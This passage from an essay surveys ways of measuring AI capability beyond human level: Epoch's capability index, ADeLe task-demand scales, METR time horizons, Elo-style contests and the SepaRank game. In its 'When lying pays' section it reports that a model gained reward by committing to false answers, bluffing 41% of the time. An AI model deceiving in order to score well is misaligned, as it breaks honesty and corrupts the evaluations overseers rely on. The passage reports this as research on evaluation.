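The scale's prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second factor besides general capability, called "Claudiness", which reflects strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

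The index also doesn't include any people, which limits its use for measuring superhuman ability. Adding them would not be simple, because most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse has been true for many models. A single scale can't rank people and those models correctly on both tests.

### When every test is nearly full

Epoch AI notes that the ECI has no maximum, just as Elo ratings in chess have none. That is true of the formula, but the tests behind it measure ability poorly once systems score near 100%. A test gives the most information about a system that scores 50% on it. At 95%, each question gives about a fifth as much information, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth.

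Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. On this test alone, a score of 98% corresponds to an ECI of about 164, 99% to 167 and 99.9% to 178. Only a handful of questions separates these scores, yet the last step of 11 points equals most of a year's progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Errors in a test, like those in MMLU, make the estimates worse, because a flawless system loses marks to them and the formula then gives it the ECI of a fairly good one.

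Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A system that scored above 90% on all but three of its tests would therefore get no ECI. That is better than a made-up number, but a regulator who relied on the index would lose it just when a system became unusually capable. (A very weak system would be missing too, for the opposite reason.)

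New tests can extend the scale only once some systems do reasonably well on them. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high, because nearly all the scores on those benchmarks are close to zero. When the best systems score 1% or 2%, the test might be slightly or enormously too hard for them. Scores from better systems eventually show which is true, and the estimates for all systems then change. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift even when its own scores stay the same.

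A sudden leap in ability would break the chain. Suppose a system gets 99% on every existing test and 60% on a new one where all earlier systems got nothing. With slopes of 1, it would have to be at least about five units above the earlier systems, since with a smaller gap they would have answered at least 1% of the new questions. But the gap could also be fifty units, and we couldn't determine its size from the scores without a system in between.

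### Rating what each task demands

An ECI value depends on which other models and tests are in the data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature*, April 2026) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that rates the tasks themselves, so its results don't depend on which other models are in the data.

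Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from level 0, where a task doesn't need the ability, to level 5 and above. A written guide describes every level and gives three examples. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

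GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and the correlation between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

The researchers then give the questions to a system and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. For each scale, they use only questions where no other demand is higher than the one being measured, so that a failure is likely to come from that ability. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the set would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the model's level would still be 4.3.

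Measuring the amount of work on a separate scale prevents errors caused by a question's length from being mistaken for weaker ability. Test builders often make a question harder by adding steps. A system that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though none of them is harder than the first. On most benchmarks, the lower score would look like weaker arithmetic.

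A set of levels can also explain why a system fails a task. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale. To make numerical predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model for each of 15 AI systems. Each model takes a question's 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the system will answer correctly.

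They compared ADeLe's forecasts with forecasts based on the wording of the question, including some from language models trained for the purpose. On questions like those in the training data, ADeLe separated successes from failures about as well as the best rival. Its stated probabilities were considerably more accurate, so when it gave a 70% chance, the system succeeded close to 70% of the time. ADeLe was clearly better on tasks and benchmarks that the forecasters had never seen. Methods that rely on wording can pick up quirks of particular tests, which don't help when the test changes.

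This is closer to what a regulator needs than a good fit to old scores, since dangerous uses of a system will seldom resemble its test questions. But the new tasks in these trials were text questions with known answers. Zhou and colleagues warn that the forecasts could be less accurate if a system's abilities are far above the levels in the test set. Most of the benchmarks also require no modelling of minds, an ability that matters for manipulation.

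ADeLe has an advantage over factor analysis because it measures each system independently of the others, while the factors in factor analysis depend on the group of test takers. Zhou and colleagues describe two studies that used factor analysis on language models. One found three factors and the other found one.

Everything at level 5 or above currently counts as one level, so somebody would have to write descriptions of the higher levels to extend the scale. Zhou and colleagues expect that later versions could include tasks at level 7 or 8 without much effect on the estimates for older systems. But any rater, human or machine, who can't do either kind of task may find it hard to tell a level 7 task from a level 8 one. Mathematicians, for example, often have little idea how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it.

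### Levels defined by how many people would succeed

One proposal would define each level by the share of the world's population that would succeed at its tasks, because a written description of "level 4" is open to interpretation. Human baselines usually come from narrow groups, such as students or paid programmers, so the proposal is to start with large existing datasets, including international school tests, and use language models to estimate how everyone else would do.

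Within the human range, a level indicates what share of people can do a task. Suppose each step up the scale makes that share ten times smaller, so that one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a thousand can do a level 3 task. With a little over eight billion people alive, about eight could do a level 9 task. At level 10, the expected number falls below one.

A sample of 100,000 people will contain about one person who can do a level 5 task and probably nobody who can do a level 6 one. Higher levels have to be estimated by extending a curve, and the result depends heavily on which curve is used. A bell curve and a similar model, the logistic, look almost the same in the middle. If both have the same average and spread, the top tenth of people starts at 1.28 standard deviations above average on the bell curve and 1.21 on the logistic. For the top one person in ten billion, the figures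 are 6.4 and 12.7. There aren't enough people alive to test which curve is right that far out.

We could still define a level 12 task as one that the best person in an imaginary population of a trillion could do. This makes some sense for tasks like mathematics, since a larger population would presumably include a few better mathematicians. But no human could read a million papers in an hour, however large the population, so that task would have an infinite level even though a computer can do it easily. Above the human range, the scale would mix tasks that need rare talent with tasks that merely don't suit a human brain. A population-based scale can show that a system has passed everyone alive, but measuring how far it has passed them requires other evidence.

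### What one unit is worth

According to Epoch AI, the ECI is linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Epoch AI also makes the safer claim that other things we care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI.

Test scores mostly show the order of capabilities rather than the distances between them. The Mohs scale has the same limitation. It ranks minerals by which scratches which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. Diamond is much further above corundum in hardness than corundum is above topaz, but scratching can't show this. An item response model gets the size of each step by assuming that scores on every test rise with capability along the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope. If we stretched the top of the capability scale by any amount and bent the curves to match, every predicted score would stay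 the same.

If all tests had the same slope, one unit of ability would multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every question, regardless of difficulty. The unit would then have a definite meaning, much as a gap in Elo ratings does. But slopes differ between tests. Epoch AI gives WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08. Ten ECI points multiply a system's odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI and by about two on WeirdML. Even a uniform scale would measure success at answering test questions, which may rise faster or slower than the ability to run a laboratory or break into a bank.

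The choice of unit can make the same progress look steady or explosive. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. If three systems are spaced one unit apart, the two steps between them are equal in capability, but the second step is about 40 times the first in time horizon. Both scales fit the scores equally well, so whether AI is accelerating depends on what it is supposed to be getting better at.

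Comparing speeds on one scale is more modest and more useful, though the result depends on the tests. Epoch AI finds that the best models gained 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year before. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do especially well at mathematics and code. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If test builders were adding many hard tests of that kind at the same time, some of the speed-up could come from the tests. The speed-up is so large that I don't expect this to explain all of it.

 

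An alarm based on the index would also give too many false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated progress that suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. That error rate is acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but it is too high to justify halting a company's work.

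### Who picks the tests, and where the data ends

Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same, because the method uses one average score per benchmark. Fitting the model to individual answers would solve this, but many developers don't publish them. Until they do, a regulator who uses such an index has to set both the list of tests and their weights in advance.

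Like an average, the general index can hide a specialized model's strengths. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes tests that the general one leaves out. Epoch AI scales all three to match the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model that scores 160 overall. This doesn't show that AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at anything else.

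Forecasts also extend to levels that existing tests can barely distinguish. Epoch AI's trend line reaches an ECI of about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. On ARC-AGI, the formula gives an expected score of 99.4% for an ECI of 170 and 99.99% for an ECI of 190. That 20-point difference in ECI is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but on ARC-AGI it amounts to about one question in 170. WeirdML scores rise more gradually with ECI, so that test would still separate the two systems, at 88% and 97%. Beyond the range of the hardest test in the collection, a higher ECI no longer predicts any result that a tester could check.

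Ho and colleagues ask what tasks we should expect from a system that is two "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" better than today's best, but have no firm answer. They also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been too low for the following year, because reasoning models were about to arrive. A regulator can use the index to decide which systems to examine first and when to recheck its older findings. To set a limit, the regulator would do better to name a particular task and success rate, because the meaning of "ECI 180" will depend on tests that nobody has written yet.

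## Measuring in human working time and group size

Most people have a fair idea of what a skilled worker can do in an hour or a week, whereas a score on a capability index means little to somebody who doesn't know the index. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of the tasks a system completes with a 50% success rate.

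### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has to be self-contained and have a result that a computer can check. It also has to be a single coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

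METR then pays skilled people, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who tried the task during quality checks. Because the people it times are new to the project, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

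To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and keeps it working through many steps. The staff adjust this setup on a few practice tasks, run the model six times on each real task, and check suspicious runs for cheating. Then they fit a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time people need, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which P is 50%), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve as the item response models, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

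Suppose the 50% horizon, h, is four hours. If k is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If k is 0.5, it succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon because two systems with the same 50% horizon can differ this much in reliability.

Tasks of similar length also vary in how difficult they are for a model. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

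The time horizon is the amount of serial human labour, meaning work done one step after another, that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. One of the measure's main authors clarified this in a January note for METR (2026), because people often mistake the time horizon for the time an AI can work unattended. The AI usually finishes the work several times faster than a human would.

### From minutes to 27 hours

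In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and published new estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

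GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The larger set soon became too easy as well. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

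The curve can't be placed accurately without tasks that the system fails. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a time horizon of 150 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. That estimate came from a set of short tasks, many of which the model had mastered. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes.

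In its update of 20 November 2026, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its earlier ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, both on coding tasks and on optimisation tasks, which are scored by how good the result is. Kinniment and colleagues also model METR's own index, the MCI. The results cover only public models, and Anthropic was already using unreleased ones, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article on METR's separate study of the company.

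The time-horizon method doesn't suit the judgement tasks on which models lagged, which are also in the update. A success rate of zero, as for the AI-designed evaluations, doesn't show whether the designs were nearly good enough or hopeless. Testers can compare models with people at scoring philosophical arguments, but an extra week of work may not bring anybody closer to the right score, so hours are a poor measure of difficulty. Kinniment and colleagues did find models improving on tasks that are hard to score. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

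### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, which helps in setting a safety margin for the next few months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task were twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double and the ratios between models would stay the same.

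An error that affected only the long tasks would matter more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

The same increase in human working time doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to convert human time into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the 2-to-30-minute range lies between the time horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the 17-fold increase from one to the other required little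 improvement.

METR's critics also object to how few tasks it uses. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks that take two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. Descriptions of the tasks are public, so a company could train its models on the same kinds of work, perhaps without meaning to affect the result.

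METR's staff accept part of this. In the comments on that essay, one of the measure's original authors listed the limited number and range of tasks among its biggest problems. Another staff member disputed the essay's claim that the exponential trend comes from the choice of curve, and showed that the trend is still exponential with a different curve. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

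METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which makes it harder for models to memorise answers but doesn't stop companies from training models on similar work. Evidence from other fields better answers the objection that the trend reflects only what companies train for. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) analyses nine benchmarks in areas including science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving. Horizons grew at broadly similar rates, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a system's time horizon always refers to a particular kind of work. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* questions whether task length is suitable for comparing AI performance across many domains.

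### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. A computer scores the results. The system doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and is seldom penalised for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

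METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It found that AI did worse on the messier tasks in its set, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. METR says code that passes automatic checks often isn't ready to use because of problems with testing, formatting and quality.

Data from inside AI companies give some idea of the difference. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve like METR's, drawn through these two figures, crosses 50% success at about two hours and 80% at about 15 minutes. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam gets a similar 16 minutes for 80% success at OpenAI. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. He calculates that horizons projected from benchmarks are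 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would turn METR's 27 hours into 2.7, close to the two hours at OpenAI. At 80% success, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. If the correction is about right, messy work mainly makes AI less reliable, and a rule that sets a limit in hours needs to specify both the success rate and how well the people know the job.

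### What longer tasks would cost

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold a year, from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 270 hours a year later, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. At an illustrative $100 an hour, one timed attempt would then cost $27,000, and two attempts at each of fifty tasks would cost $2.7 million. After another year, a single attempt would take 2,700 hours and cost $270,000.

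A government could afford this, but it couldn't make people work faster. Someone working 40 hours a week needs about 3.6 months to finish a 620-hour task. For longer tasks, AI horizons would double before anybody completed one attempt. On the current trend, horizons would reach 620 hours in spring 2028. A 2,700-hour attempt would take over 15 months, during which horizons would grow about twentyfold.

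Testers can estimate the length of a task instead, as METR did for most of its long tasks, but estimates are harder to check when fewer people have done comparable work. Rebuilding existing software makes scoring easier, because testers can compare the copy with the original, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would take a person. In April 2026 METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed coding tasks estimated to take people weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line program.

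### When no amount of time is enough

METR averages the times of people who succeed, so its method cannot assign a time to a task at which everyone fails. Before November 2026, mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years without producing an accepted proof. Nobody knows whether they would have needed another ten years or another thousand. For such a problem, testers can record a lower bound, such as "more than 2,000 hours", based on the longest serious attempt that failed. Two systems that solved many such problems would get the same label, even if their abilities differed greatly.

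Human working time can't measure a task's difficulty when the task is hard because of its deadline, such as reading a message and blocking it within a thousandth of a second. Testers should measure speed directly in such cases.

Even when people succeed at a task, its length doesn't show how rare the necessary talent is. If a grandmaster finds a chess move in one minute and no ordinary player ever finds it, averaging only the successful times makes it a one-minute task. Copying a large archive by hand might take 10,000 hours but need no special talent. A system could therefore gain a longer horizon by staying organised for longer, without having better ideas.

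Optimisation poses a different problem because the work often has no endpoint. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring optimisation ability with an "expenditure horizon" and illustrated it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### Tens of thousands of experts

One person's working time is a small unit for measuring a system that might compete with whole organisations, so Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with groups. Their minimum is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system would also finish the same work in about a tenth of the time or less. A group that size is comparable to an entire research field or a large corporation.

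Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, so the standard for the AI would otherwise keep rising. With good enough tools, the experts could even build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology wouldn't be enough for that. They compare the AI with the best result the people could achieve, whether it comes from one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size, so poor coordination can't make the comparison easier for the AI.

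Nobody could run this as a test. One attempt at one problem, with twenty thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years, would take 400 million hours and cost $40 billion. Testers would have to repeat it in many fields, because the definition covers virtually all tasks, and each result would come ten years after it was needed. The experts would also have to work without using anything they had learned since 2010.

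If METR's trend continued, it would reach 400 million hours in about seven years, and 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's work, in under three. Neither date forecasts when AI will beat the group, because a time horizon measures serial work and most of the group's hours run in parallel. A thousand people working for an hour generally can't do what one person does in a thousand hours, or the reverse.

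A small experiment could at least show how results improve with group size. Testers could give the same problem to teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 experts for a week, then see where an AI system falls on the curve. At $100 an hour per person, the largest team would cost about $256,000 per problem. Estimating what 20,000 people could do in ten years would still mean extrapolating to a group about 300 times larger, working for about 500 times longer. A week is also too short to show the breakthroughs that a research field makes over a decade.

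Testers can compare a system with larger groups by using past research efforts. When a system solves a problem that a whole field has failed to solve for decades, it has outperformed that field's actual efforts, though the field probably never worked on the problem as one coordinated team. Problems already solved are less useful because a model may have read the solution. To use them fairly, testers would need a model trained only on text from before the discovery.

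Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. Testers could try this on a small scale by giving the same problems to an AI system alone and to the system with a team of experts. If the team improves the results, people are still contributing something. If it doesn't, the experts may have nothing to add, or they may be bad at working with the system. Genewein and colleagues prefer their comparison with unaided experts, partly because people who can use a powerful AI become more capable themselves, which could make this alternative standard much harder to meet.

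## Ranking systems by contests between them

Comparisons with people get harder to run as systems surpass human ability, but two systems can always compete with each other. A relative rating is a score computed from the results of such contests. As in chess, nobody has to know what excellent work looks like as long as there is a way to decide who won.

### How wins become a scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone showed how to infer a hidden scale from repeated comparisons between pairs. Suppose each player's performance varies from game to game around an average. The player with the higher average usually wins, but upsets are more common when the two averages are closer, so we can estimate the gap from the results alone.

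The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 gives each player a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If A is three times as strong as B, A should win 75% of their games. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for American chess, turns these ratios into differences. A player who leads by d rating points should score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win:

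E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200, 10^(−200/400) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 76%, or odds of 3.16 to 1. Every further 200 points multiplies the odds by 3.16, so a lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1, or 99%. We can therefore predict a match between two players who have never met, if a chain of opponents connects them. This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of a question.

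Chess federations update a player's rating after each game or tournament by adding the difference between the actual and expected score, multiplied by a constant often called K. If K is 32, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. Researchers who rate AI systems usually fit ratings to all the results at once instead.

The rating formula assumes that one number per system is enough to predict results. Suppose system A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. All three get the same rating, and the formula predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Testers should compare the predictions with the results for each pair before they trust a ranking.

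### What chess engines show

A Swedish association that played chess programs against one another rated the best program of the year at 1631 in 1984 and 3573 in 2020, an average gain of 54 points a year. In 2000, when people could still win some games, it adjusted its scale using matches against human players. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Taken at face value, the 2020 program's 691-point lead means Carlsen would score about 2% against it, but that prediction depends on twenty years of games played only between programs.

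Other lists have no such link. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines, rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. We can't compare that rating with Carlsen's 2882, because the list is based only on games between engines.

Chess also shows that scores in a contest can reach a ceiling, as they can on a test. Schröder, in *Diary STC rating list*, reports 27,000 games by a January 2026 version of Stockfish, which won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. It scored 64%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 100 points over its opponents. It won 87% of the games that weren't drawn, which would correspond to a lead of about 330. From the normal starting position, a good enough engine can probably force a draw whenever it plays white. Even a perfect opponent would then score no more than about 75% against it, a lead of 191 points.

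Testers get around this by starting games from positions that favour one side and having each engine play both sides. The Stockfish project reports that version 18 won four times as many of these game pairs as it lost against version 17, although its rating gain was at most 46 points, which corresponds to scoring 57% of the available game points. Finding out which of two nearly equal engines is stronger can still take thousands of games, and the result applies only to the hardware and thinking time used in the test.

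Contests between AI systems will have the same problem on any task where both sides can achieve the best possible result. Two systems that never make mistakes on tax returns will draw every time, even if one is much better than the other at harder work.

### Systems that set each other problems

Most work doesn't have a winner, but systems can compete at it by setting each other problems, as mathematicians once did. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each gave a notary thirty problems for the other to solve within fifty days. Tartaglia solved all thirty and Fior solved none. The public could see who had won without understanding Tartaglia's method.

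*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) ran duels of this kind between 18 models. A puzzle is a short program that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. The proposer must also supply a solution, and if it fails when the program is run, the opponent gets the point. If it works, the proposer scores only when the opponent can't find a solution, and otherwise nobody scores. The models took turns as proposer for 14 rounds. The tournament of 918 duels cost about $2,400, and no human had to write or mark a puzzle.

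The resulting ratings agreed fairly well with five established tests, with rank correlations from 0.69 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.84 for ARC-AGI. But GPT-5.4 was rated 301 points above GPT-5.5, a gap that predicts GPT-5.4 would score 85% of the points in contests between them. GPT-5.5 did better on four of the five tests.

Part of that lead may come from the strongest proposers' preference for ciphers and similar functions, which are easy to compute in one direction and very hard to reverse. The proposer starts from a secret input and works forwards, while the solver has to work backwards. In one of GPT-5.4's puzzles, for example, six lines of code hid the task of finding a factor of a huge number, and GPT-5.4 already knew the factor because it had chosen it.

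Henniger and Poesia later gave each model its own puzzles to solve without its notes. About 15% of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles defeated both the original opponent and GPT-5.4 itself, compared with 5% across all models. They take this as a sign of genuine difficulty, but we would also expect it if knowing the answer in advance made the puzzles easy to write.

In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and attempted the problems written by the others. An item response model rates the solvers and the problems, and each model's rating as a writer is the average difficulty of its problems. If any solver disagrees with the writer's answer, another model checks whether the problem makes sense and which answer is right.

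GPT-5.4 was the best solver, with a solving rating of 2268 against 2214 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini wrote harder problems and came first overall because the two roles counted equally. About 39% of the valid problems were useless for ranking because every solver got them right. But 28% of the problems written by the two newest models were too hard for at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8% of the problems written by the other models. If that pattern continues, each stronger system will write harder problems.

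Both contests use only problems whose answers a program can check or, in MathDuels, another model can verify. This excludes strategy, research judgement and most other work where success is a matter of opinion.

### SepaRank: a reward for dividing the field

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest, SepaRank, that can include such questions and needs no judge. One model, the proposer, writes a question with two possible answers, A and B, and commits to one, which then counts as correct. Several other models, the solvers, each give a probability that the answer is A.

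Each solver's penalty is the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for A, 0 for B). The proposer's reward depends on the variance of the solvers' probabilities, a measure of how widely they differ. Suppose the proposer has committed to A:

| Solver | Probability given to A | Brier loss | Squared distance from the average of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
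| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.111 |

The variance is the average of the last column, 0.08. SepaRank multiplies it by 4 so that rewards run from 0 to 1, and this proposer gets 0.33.

A solver minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting the probability it actually assigns. If it assigns A a probability of 0.7, its expected loss is 0.21 if it reports 0.7, but 0.30 if it reports 1.

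This also means a proposer gains nothing by asking private questions. If it asks whether it is thinking of an even number, sensible solvers all report 0.5. Each loses 0.25, but the variance is zero, so the proposer scores zero. The same should happen if a proposer multiplies two secret primes and asks about the factors, a trick that works in a duel.

This protection depends on solvers giving less confident answers when they are more likely to be wrong. GPT-4o-mini was so often confident and wrong that its average loss was 0.388, when answering 0.5 every time would have given it a loss of only 0.25. A proposer could earn easy rewards by confusing such weak models. The organisers therefore choose the strongest models as solvers more and more often as the game goes on, so that a question has to divide strong models to earn a large reward.

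Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models and panels of five. In one version, proposers wrote short programs and committed to the output. In the other, they asked questions in plain language. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both. According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper, GPT-5.5 scored 12.9 ± 1.5 in the program version, GPT-5.4 scored 9.7 ± 1.8, and third-placed Qwen 3.7-Max scored 3.3 ± 2.8. In the plain-language version, the gap between the top two was too small to distinguish from chance.

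The rankings also agreed with 13 established tests, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.95. These figures are rough because, with only 11 models, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true one from about 0.65 to 0.97. To save money, Han and colleagues also ran the models with little or no reasoning. Agreement with ordinary tests is weak evidence about superhuman systems, since it shows only that SepaRank works where those tests still work.

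### When lying pays

In the program version, 87% of the commitments matched the program's output. But false commitments earned 2.4 times the reward of honest ones, probably because they separated solvers that worked out the output from solvers that expected a false answer. According to the summary, GPT-5.5, the winner, committed to a false answer 41% of the time. It sometimes used the same template with an honest answer in one round and a false one in another.

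Claude Opus 4.8 committed honestly 97.5% of the time and put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, so the solvers mostly agreed on the answers and the model earned almost nothing as a proposer. It came fifth, although only two models had a lower Brier loss.

A high SepaRank score can therefore reflect skill at bluffing as well as at reasoning. For programs, the organiser can fix this by running the code and using the real output. Plain-language questions have no such fix, so solvers may end up predicting the proposer's claim rather than the truth. In a further test with more reasoning, one model's question was whether 2 + 2 equals 4, and its committed answer was "no". Qwen 3.7-Max treated this opponent as unpredictable and reported 0.5 to limit its losses.

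Proposers also copied one another. According to the summary, duplicate questions in the plain-language version rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five, so the later rounds added less new information than the same number of early rounds.

### Debate before a judge

Debate still relies on a judge, though with less for the judge to check. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which one wins.

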